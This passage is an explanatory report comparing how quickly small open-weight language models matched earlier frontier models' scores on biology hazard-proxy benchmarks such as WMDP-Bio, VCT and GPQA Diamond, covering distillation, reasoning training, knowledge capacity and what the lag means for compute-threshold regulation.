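# Small open AI models and earlier frontier scores on biology hazard tests: the evidence, the lag in months, and the consequences for compute thresholds

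## What is being compared, and on which tests?

Small open AI models are language models that anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. Between 2024 and 2026, the best ones matched scores on biology tests that only the leading companies' models had achieved some months earlier. Biosecurity researchers and AI developers use several of those tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Lawmakers have written rules for powerful models that apply only above a set amount of training computation. Whether small models undermine these rules depends on which models and tests are compared, and on what each test's scores mean.

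One such comparison is between OpenAI's o1-mini and a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. It is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists o1-mini at 60% on GPQA Diamond, and at 62% on the model's high reasoning setting. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. DeepSeek's model, published in January 2025, also scores 62% in Epoch AI's table. DeepSeek made it by distillation, which is training a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student was a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the teacher was R1, DeepSeek's own much larger reasoning model.

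The two releases were about four months apart. This interval is the lag, the number of months between the first frontier model to reach a score and the first small open-weight model to reach at least that score. Even with a lag of only four months, DeepSeek's small model still trailed the best model of its day. OpenAI's o1 had come out in December 2024, and Epoch AI lists it at 75%.

### Parameters, weights and compute

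A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI keeps the weights of o1-mini private and sells access to the model, so it can filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable publicly known at a given date, and it can fall well behind newer models within months.

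"Small" here means up to about 35 billion parameters, a limit based on hardware. Epoch AI's yardstick is a single top gaming card priced under $2,500, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes and does not fit. Users get around this by rounding each parameter to about four bits, which slightly reduces accuracy but shrinks the model to roughly 16 gigabytes and leaves room for the text it is processing.

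Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Many developers do not publish the figure, but a rule of thumb gets close to it:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four more operations.

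In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute was about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It uses compute as a proxy for capability, so it misses a small model that matches the scores of last year's frontier models but was trained with far less compute than the threshold.

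The formula uses only the parameters that are active for each token. In a dense model, that is all of them. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model of this kind, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text, with 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active for any one token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twenty times too much.

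The formula can omit compute used after pretraining, as it does for Beam. Beam's D covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the 3.3 × 10²⁴ figure excludes the reinforcement learning that followed. In that later stage, which Reflection AI ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors, the model practised tasks and received a reward for success.

### Two meanings of "small"

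Writers use "small" to mean either that a model has few parameters or that it was trained with little compute, and the evidence mixes the two. The number of parameters determines who can run the model, because all of them have to fit in memory, even the inactive ones. Training compute determines whether a compute threshold applies.

The hardware needed to run a model and the compute used to train it often rise together, but two models with similar training compute can need very different hardware. Beam has about 63 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and is too large for any gaming card, yet it used less than five times as much pretraining compute. A dense model with 32 billion parameters does fit on such a card after rounding. It reaches Beam's pretraining compute after about 17 trillion tokens, not many more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, a model a quarter of the size.

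Qwen3 30B-A3B, one of the small models in Epoch AI's table, has three billion active parameters (the "A3B" in its name). It takes up as much memory as a dense model with 30 billion parameters but needs only about a tenth as much compute per training token.

For a distilled model such as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter one, the formula counts the operations used to train the student but not those used to train the teacher, R1, without which the student would not have its score. Whether a regulator should count R1's operations is a legal question. In the score comparisons, "small" always refers to the number of parameters, because that is how Epoch AI and most others choose their models.

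### The tests at a glance

Researchers cannot safely or legally test directly whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so they use hazard proxies, which are tests of knowledge or skill related to dangerous biological work. The main tests differ so much in format that the same percentage can mean opposite things.

| Test | Size and format | Score from guessing | Human reference | Access |
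|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 questions, four options, one correct | 25% | None from its makers | Public |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 questions, 101 of them without images; select every correct statement | A few per cent at most | 22.1%, average virologist on matched questions | Private |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Text only; select every correct statement | A few per cent at most | 31%, experts on matched questions | Private |
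| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 200 questions, text only; select every correct statement | A few per cent at most | 33%, median expert on matched questions | Private |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | 96 questions, free-form answers | Near zero | Below 14%, mean of PhD-level biologists | Private |
| ProtocolQA | 82 questions, multiple choice | Well above zero | 54% on an open-ended version, expert at the 80th percentile | Public |
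| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions, 19 of them in biology; four options, one correct | 25% | 65%, experts on the wider GPQA set | Public |

A score of 25% is what a coin-tosser would get on WMDP-Bio. On VCT it beats the average virologist.

### WMDP-Bio: knowledge next to the hazard

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The paper reports 1,520 biology questions, but the set that testers now use has 1,273. That number appears in both Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025).

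The biology questions cover subjects such as the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, dual-use virology (work that can serve both medicine and harm), and research on viral vectors and enhanced pathogens. A public test could hardly include the dangerous knowledge itself, so Li and colleagues looked for knowledge that is a precursor to it, a component of it or closely related to it. Two more experts then checked each biology question for sensitive content.

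A model's neighbouring knowledge may be a poor guide to its dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this with a private test of 122 biosecurity questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models, of 7 and 34 billion parameters, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. Scores on both sets also fell together after the researchers applied a technique for deleting hazardous knowledge from a model. This is some evidence that the public questions are a fair guide to dangerous knowledge, though it comes from only two models.

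A high score on the test does not show that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues state that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order. Ho and Berg are blunter, and compare many of the questions to a science quiz.

The test procedure has also changed. Li and colleagues used whichever letter from A to D the model assigned the highest probability, with no written reasoning. Meta let each model write up to 65,536 tokens before answering. Two WMDP-Bio scores from different years may therefore come from quite different procedures.

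### VCT: troubleshooting in the virology laboratory

Of the hazard proxies, biosecurity specialists tend to take the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) most seriously. Laboratory experiments often go wrong, and much of what experienced virologists know about fixing them is not in any textbook. Each VCT question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and the model must work out what went wrong or what to do next.

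SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the biosecurity non-profit built its test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was close to six), and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with access to web search and removed those they answered correctly. It kept 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. The test excludes general molecular biology and virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous to include.

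In the usual format a question comes with a list of statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Reflection AI, which ran the test on 13 open-weight models, writes the rule as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × (number of questions on which the selected set equals the correct set)

In this formula, N is the number of questions. There is no partial credit, so guessing is nearly useless. Questions in the current version have between four and ten statements. With four, there are 15 possible non-empty selections, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time. With ten, there are 1,023, and the chance drops to about 0.1%.

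The rule also helps to explain why the human scores look so poor. SecureBio gave each virologist questions from that person's declared areas of expertise, and the average score was 22.1%. Ho and Berg note that the virologists could use the internet. SecureBio thinks the answer key represents the agreed view of a few specialists, which any one specialist is worse than expected at guessing.

No virologist answered every question, so a model's overall accuracy and the virologists' 22.1% cover different sets of questions. The fairer method compares the model with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered, and SecureBio reports the result as a percentile. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test and outscored 94% of the virologists in these comparisons.

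A "VCT score" can refer to any of four sets of questions, because SecureBio has revised the test and either version can be run in full or with only the text-only questions. A match between two models' scores means little unless both answered the same set. Many small models cannot process images, so testers give them the text-only questions. Reflection AI used the July 2026 version, which has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part.

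### SecureBio's three other knowledge tests

SecureBio built two more tests modeled on VCT. Both are text-only and require the test-taker to select every correct statement. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that, according to SecureBio, an expert panel identified as especially concerning for misuse. It is closer to the hazard than VCT is. Meta reports a human expert score of 31% and lists the test under private evaluations of high-risk capabilities, which is more serious than the "dual-use" label it gives VCT.

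The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test measures hazard less directly. Its 200 questions cover routine techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as getting DNA into bacteria or detecting a protein in a sample. The median expert scores about 33% on matched questions. A high score shows that a model is a useful laboratory assistant, which is relevant to weapons because dangerous work needs the same basic techniques as other laboratory work.

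World-Class Biology is meant to test knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and PhD-level biologists average less than 14% on it. The current release has 96 questions in 46 research scenarios. OpenAI used an earlier release, with 70 questions, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The model writes a free-form answer, and a grader, usually another AI model, checks it for required points and for errors it must avoid. Reflection AI used a jury of three graders and went with the majority. A different jury might well give somewhat different scores, which is a reason to prefer comparisons from a single tester. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of its results for models from nine companies, all of which it ran with identical settings.

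Refusals distort all these scores. On VCT, HPCT and MBCT, Reflection AI counts a refusal as a wrong answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions in HPCT and that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. A small model that answers everything can therefore have higher raw accuracy than a more capable model that refuses many questions. SecureBio also calculates accuracy on the answered questions alone. This removes that problem but introduces a milder one, because models that refuse different questions are then scored on different sets of questions.

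### ProtocolQA and other tests of laboratory protocols

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a public collection of biology research tasks from the non-profit FutureHouse. The question writers took published protocols, the written instructions for experiments, and changed or removed a step in each. The model reads the faulty protocol and a description of a disappointing result, then chooses the change that would fix the problem. Meta's version has 82 questions.

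Guessing can raise scores on a multiple-choice test, so OpenAI rewrote this one to require short written answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives the human baseline for the rewritten version as 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. That baseline is not comparable to a model's score on the multiple-choice version.

Nothing in ProtocolQA is specific to dangerous organisms. Ho and Berg also doubt that planted errors resemble the mistakes people make at the bench, and point out that a real user could simply look up the correct protocol. Later tests respond to complaints of this kind:

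- Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, replaced ProtocolQA with 125 harder questions. The protocols are longer, some are unpublished, and the model has to name a single error in its own words.
- OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench consists of 52 protocols that scientists with PhDs had used themselves and that are not online, with three short-answer questions on each. Twelve independent experts supplied the human baseline.
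- BioLP-Bench, which is public, mixes one kind of change that would ruin an experiment with others that are harmless. The model has to find the mistake that matters, and another model grades the answer.

### GPQA Diamond: mostly physics and chemistry

The opening comparison uses GPQA, a general test of hard science rather than a hazard proxy, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. People who had or were working towards a PhD wrote four-option questions in their own fields. Other experts in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite having full access to the web and typically spending more than half an hour on a question. The Diamond set keeps the 198 questions that the expert checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. Because the questions were selected partly on whether experts got them right,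 the 65% is only a loose guide to what an expert would score on Diamond.

Of those 198 questions, 19 are in biology, just under 10%. Most estimates of the lag between small and frontier models still rely on this test, because developers have run it on almost every model and the scores go back to 2023. A score of 62% means about 123 correct answers, which a model could reach whether it got all the biology questions right or all of them wrong. Scoring the biology questions separately would not reveal much either, since each answer would move the result by more than five percentage points. Ho and Berg plot the biology part of GPQA separately, but Epoch AI's table has only the overall score, so the four months between o1-mini and DeepSeek's small model mainly reflect performance in physics and chemistry.

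## How does a small model come to match a much larger one?

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model matched o1-mini after training on about 800,000 worked answers, most of them from a model some twenty times its size. The company described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first step was to get a large model to produce reasoning worth copying.

### Reasoning training

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It then applied reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, code and logic with answers that a program could check. In the first version, R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned a reward for a correct final result and for keeping its reasoning inside the required markers. The training program then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

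A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's reward, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. A is the advantage, which sets how strongly the program pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are right, or all wrong, the comparison gives no signal, so training needs hard problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

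DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, though self-checking did not factor into the rewards.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for sticking to one language. After further training, R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a little below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

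### The distillation, step by step

To produce text for the student models, DeepSeek had the version of R1 from after that first round of reinforcement learning answer a large set of problems several times each. DeepSeek kept only the correct answers, and for some problems it used DeepSeek-V3 to check them against a reference solution. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 worked answers. DeepSeek then added roughly 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of which it reused from V3's training data.

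The dataset contains 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and code make up three-quarters of the examples. Science and engineering account for 10,124, or 1.3%.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on this collection, going through it two or three times. Much as in pretraining, the program adjusts the student's weights to make each token of a worked answer more likely given the tokens before it. This requires only the teacher's text, not its weights. Three passes come to about 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that doing so would raise their scores substantially.

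The table gives DeepSeek's results as the percentage correct on a single attempt, averaged over 64 attempts per question for the students and R1.

| Model | Starting point | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.8 | 28.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1 | 55.5 |
| Student, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| Student, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 69.7 |
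| Student, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 62.1 | 72.6 |
| Student, 70 billion | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| R1, 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| o1-mini, size undisclosed | – | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o, size undisclosed | – | 49.9 | 9.3 |

Other testers have confirmed the 32-billion-parameter result. Epoch AI's page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* gives 64%, and a research group's test notes, *First-step Evaluation Report*, give 64.3%. The result for the 14-billion-parameter student is more doubtful, because Epoch AI's comparison table lists it at 48%, eleven points below DeepSeek's figure.

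Distillation appears to have added about 23 points to the score of Llama 3.1 8B. Epoch AI lists the original model at 26%, about what guessing would give, and the distilled model that DeepSeek built on it scored 49.0%. The scores come from different testers, but the gain is twice the largest disagreement between testers described above.

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the mathematics competition, but on GPQA Diamond it trailed GPT-4o by 16 points and scored not far above guessing. What it learned from R1 helped it much more in mathematics than in science.

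### Why not train the small model directly?

DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, using problems in mathematics, code and science. The resulting model scored 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, against 62.1% for the distilled model of the same size and family. The gap was far wider on AIME 2024, at 47.0% against 72.6%.

Reinforcement learning sometimes failed altogether with still smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model made no meaningful progress on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A different 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, did improve, scoring 22.3% compared with 7.9% for its conventionally trained counterpart. A likely reason for the failures is that reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers the model already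 produces some of the time, and a weak model produces few. Training on a worked answer, by contrast, gives the student model something to learn from at every token.

This was one company's comparison using one training recipe, and a better recipe might narrow the gap. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing level may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. If so, small models will tend to reach a new level after a large model does, though not necessarily long after, since DeepSeek released the small models distilled from R1 along with R1 itself.

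### Other routes

**Developers can train a small model on more text per parameter.** Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, had about 22. For a given training budget, a larger model trained on less text would usually perform better, but a small model is cheaper to run, which can justify the extra training. Token counts have kept growing. Thinking Machines Lab reports training its 2026 model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Sebastian Raschka's notes on the model. Extra text alone did not take Llama 3.1 8B far on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 26%.

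Diminishing returns also help developers who are behind. Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* describes a simulation by the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach and Jayson Lynch. In the simulation, a model whose computing budget grows 3.6-fold each year at first pulls ahead of one built on a $1,000 budget, but the gap peaks after about five years and then shrinks.

**Copying the teacher's probabilities.** Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a closer form of distillation, which the company applied to its five dense models of up to 14 billion parameters and to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first phase resembles DeepSeek's method, with students training on answers from larger Qwen3 models. In the second phase the student writes its own answers. At each token the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher,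 which is either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B-A22B, and adjusts the student to shrink the difference. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p and q are the two models' probability distributions, and the sum runs over every possible next token x. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 20%, the student learns both numbers, whereas R1's students were trained only on the word R1 wrote. The student also gets corrections on its own mistakes. But the trainer needs the teacher's probabilities, so the method suits a company shrinking its own models, or anyone with an open-weight teacher.

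Alibaba's later *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits this kind of distillation with making its lightweight models much cheaper and easier to build. Without a separate reasoning mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 61.9% on GPQA, compared with 39.3% for the earlier Qwen3 model of the same size.

The teacher does not have to be enormous either. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of distillation during pretraining, found that a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion in a run of 300 billion tokens. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) used a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, to teach students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

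Qwen3-30B-A3B has only three billion active parameters but scores 62% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table, between the dense Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters (60%) and 32 billion (66.8%). An update three months later reached 71%. For someone with one graphics card, the main benefit of the design is speed, which makes long answers practical.

A small model can narrow the gap by doing more reasoning when it answers. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solves 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raises its score to 83.3%, above the 79.8% that R1 gets on one attempt. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% with the same number of attempts. The extra computation therefore helps mainly models that have been trained to reason. Nobody can limit how long the user of an open-weight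 model runs it.

Developers now combine these routes. Thinking Machines Lab built Inkling from scratch, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final training phase used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two weeks later the company released Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists research and fine-tuning among the reasons for publishing the weights, so other developers can build on the model as DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama. The gains have been very large at the smallest sizes. The test notes that put DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student at 64.3% give a score of 76.1% for Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-4B, which is an eighth of the size.

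### What distillation transfers poorly

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so comparing them shows what reasoning training changes when the number of parameters stays fixed. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, which needs both knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 59.1% to 71.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, it rose from 24.9% to 30.1%.

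In DeepSeek's tests, OpenAI's o1-mini beats GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond by 60.0% to 49.9%, but it scores only 7.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where GPT-4o scores 38.2%. OpenAI has not published either model's size, but it presented o1-mini as a small, cheap model specialised in reasoning. A reader who saw only the GPQA scores could not tell that o1-mini has much less factual knowledge.

DeepSeek did not report SimpleQA scores for its student models, and there is little reason to expect good ones, since only 1.3% of the training examples came from science and engineering. A student can learn how to break down a problem and check the result from the training examples, but it has to rely mostly on earlier training for the facts of virology.

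*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated how much information a model's weights can hold by training models on artificial facts, so that the researchers knew exactly how much there was to learn. Each fact had a name, an attribute and a value, such as a country, its capital and the capital's name. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and the models stored about two bits per parameter, even after the weights were rounded to eight-bit numbers. A later estimate by other researchers is 3.6 bits per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters can hold 64 billion bits, and one with 671 billion can hold about 1.3 trillion.

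The same study estimates that a model with seven billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. That assumes the model stores two bits per parameter, which requires good training conditions. A fact that appears on only a handful of web pages is repeated little in training and shares the model's capacity with everything else on the web. Lu and colleagues (2024) estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Although the two estimates cover different collections of facts, their parameter counts differ more than a hundredfold, so theoretical capacity is a poor guide to what a given model has learned.

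### Small and large models on factual recall

It is more useful to ask the models. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models. A typical question asks for the year an institution was founded, or for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of that person's work. No amount of reasoning will produce such an answer if the model has not stored it. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size:

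accuracy ≈ 24 + 16 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line's intercept of 24 follows from the sizes and scores in Li's tables. On this line, a model with 32 billion parameters gets about 48% and one with 671 billion about 69%. Real models scatter around the line, and GLM-4-32B got 50.6%, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for the older GPT-4. On GPQA Diamond, however, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scores 12 points higher than GPT-4o and, by Epoch AI's figures, twice as high as the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

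For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted recall better than the number of active parameters did. Switching on a model's reasoning mode added only 2.3 points on average and made no difference on the most obscure questions.

Li compares recall with the "Densing Law", an earlier finding that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance on standard benchmarks halves about every 3.5 months. If recall improved at the same rate, accuracy at a fixed model size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Li found that it rose by 0.13 points a month among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

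The effect of size is probably somewhat exaggerated. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six reference models of increasing size, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favours large models. This affects the flat trend over time less, because that trend compares models of similar size from different years. Refusals also distort the scores, because a model that declines to guess loses points even when it could have answered correctly.

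Qwen4-35B-A3B, Alibaba's newest compact model, may offer a way round the limit. Alibaba released it in December 2026 for use on local hardware, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Part of the model is a lookup table of short text patterns called Engram, according to *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running such models. The table can sit on an ordinary disk, and the program reads only the rows it needs. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters, 22 billion more than the model's name suggests, and the file sizes imply that the table accounts for the difference. With the table on disk, the remaining weights take between 20 and 25 gigabytes when rounded to four bits, so they fit on a gaming graphics card. A recall test like Li's could show whether the table holds rare facts or mostly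 common phrases.

### A prediction for the biology tests

A simple model shows what follows for biology. Suppose that answering a question takes stored facts and correct reasoning, and ignore lucky guesses:

P(correct) ≈ F × R

F is the chance that the model has stored the facts it needs, and R is the chance that it reasons correctly once it has them. F depends mainly on the model's size, but distillation and reasoning training raise R without making the model larger.

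When a question needs only common facts, F is close to 1 for both small and large models, so the small model matches the large one once its reasoning is good enough. It may never do so if the question needs rare facts. On Li's line, F is 0.48 for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.69 for one with 671 billion. Even with perfect reasoning, the small model can then score at most 0.48, which the large model passes once its own reasoning is right about 70% of the time (0.69 × 0.70 = 0.48).

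The two trends over time point the same way. There is a 21-fold difference in size between these models, or 4.4 halvings, which at 3.5 months each is about 15 months. The difference in recall is 21 points. At 0.13 points a month it would take more than 13 years to close, and at the top of Li's margin of error about five. Nobody should treat these as forecasts, but the contrast is large enough to survive a good deal of error. **Small models should match older frontier models sooner on biology questions that turn on reasoning than on questions that turn on rare facts.**

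This implies a rough order in which small models should match earlier frontier scores on the tests in use. GPQA Diamond should come early, and so should ProtocolQA, where the protocol in the question supplies many of the facts. WMDP-Bio should follow soon after, because although it requires more knowledge, much of that knowledge is public and a reasoning model can use the four answer options to help find the answer. VCT should take longer because it requires hands-on lab experience that is seldom described in print. World-Class Biology should come last because it requires specialist knowledge and has no answer options.

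Extending the prediction from founding years to virology is an assumption, and a small model could do better than predicted. A developer could train it heavily on biology, so that more of its limited capacity goes to relevant facts. A user could connect it to a search engine, in which case F would depend on what the search can find. But if ordinary small models without search caught up on World-Class Biology as quickly as on GPQA Diamond, the argument from stored knowledge would be wrong.

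## Which small models matched older frontier models on tests of hazard-related knowledge?

None of the nine small models compared below matches the 2023 version of GPT-4 on WMDP-Bio, the public test of hazard-related knowledge. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model scores highest of the nine but trails GPT-4 by more than six points, although it easily beats GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. Most of the nine date from 2023 or 2024, and only one has more than 14 billion parameters. Small models have improved a good deal since then, so a newer one may well have passed GPT-4 by now.

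### GPT-4 and the open models of 2023

In the paper that introduced the test, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three open-weight models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered 82.2% of the biology questions correctly, and the researchers treated this score as an upper bound on what a model could then do. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 75.3%, and Mixtral-8x7B, from the French company Mistral, scored 74.8%. Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of a smaller Mistral model, scored 63.7%.

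Small models were never far behind GPT-4 on this test. By November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 came out, Yi-34B was already within seven points of it. Yi-34B has 34 billion parameters, just inside the limit for a small model, while Mixtral, with about 47 billion, is too large to count.

With 1,273 questions, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The half-point difference between Yi-34B and Mixtral is well within that margin, but the gap between Yi-34B and GPT-4 is too large to be due to chance. Scores also depend slightly on the exact set of questions. An earlier version of the paper, which used the test's first release, reports 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, 76.3% for Yi-34B and 81.6% for GPT-4.

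Raw scores also flatter weak models, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at the rest, its score s is k + 0.25 × (1 − k), which rearranges to:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

By this measure, GPT-4 answered about 76% of the questions without guessing, Yi-34B 67% and Zephyr-7B 52%. These figures are probably too high, because a model can often rule out some options without being able to identify the right one.

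### Small models since then

Many later scores come from research on unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Researchers test the unmodified model first so they can see how far its score falls. Because they have to retrain a model many times, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are a practical choice. The larger of the small models, which would be the most likely to match GPT-4, appear less often.

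*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) includes a score for a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on biomedical text. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) includes scores for two of DeepSeek's distilled models. The other recent scores come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of the effects of filtering a model's training data. The researchers tested several popular open models for comparison with their own.

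| Model | Released | Parameters | WMDP-Bio | Tester | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undisclosed | 82.2% | Li and colleagues | Four options, no worked examples |
| Zephyr-7B | October 2023 | 7 billion | 63.7% | Li and colleagues | Most probable letter, no written reasoning |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 34 billion | 75.3% | Li and colleagues | Most probable letter, no written reasoning |
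| Mixtral-8x7B (not small) | December 2023 | 47 billion | 74.8% | Li and colleagues | Most probable letter, no written reasoning |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 69.0% | *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* | Same prompt format as Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | 8 billion | 72.4% | O'Brien and colleagues | Four options shown in the prompt |
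| Tulu-3 8B | November 2024 | 8 billion | 69.6% | O'Brien and colleagues | Four options shown in the prompt |
| OLMo-2 7B | November 2024 | 7 billion | 67.3% | O'Brien and colleagues | Four options shown in the prompt |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | January 2025 | 8 billion | 61.8% | *Reasoning Model Unlearning* | Final answer of a reasoning model |
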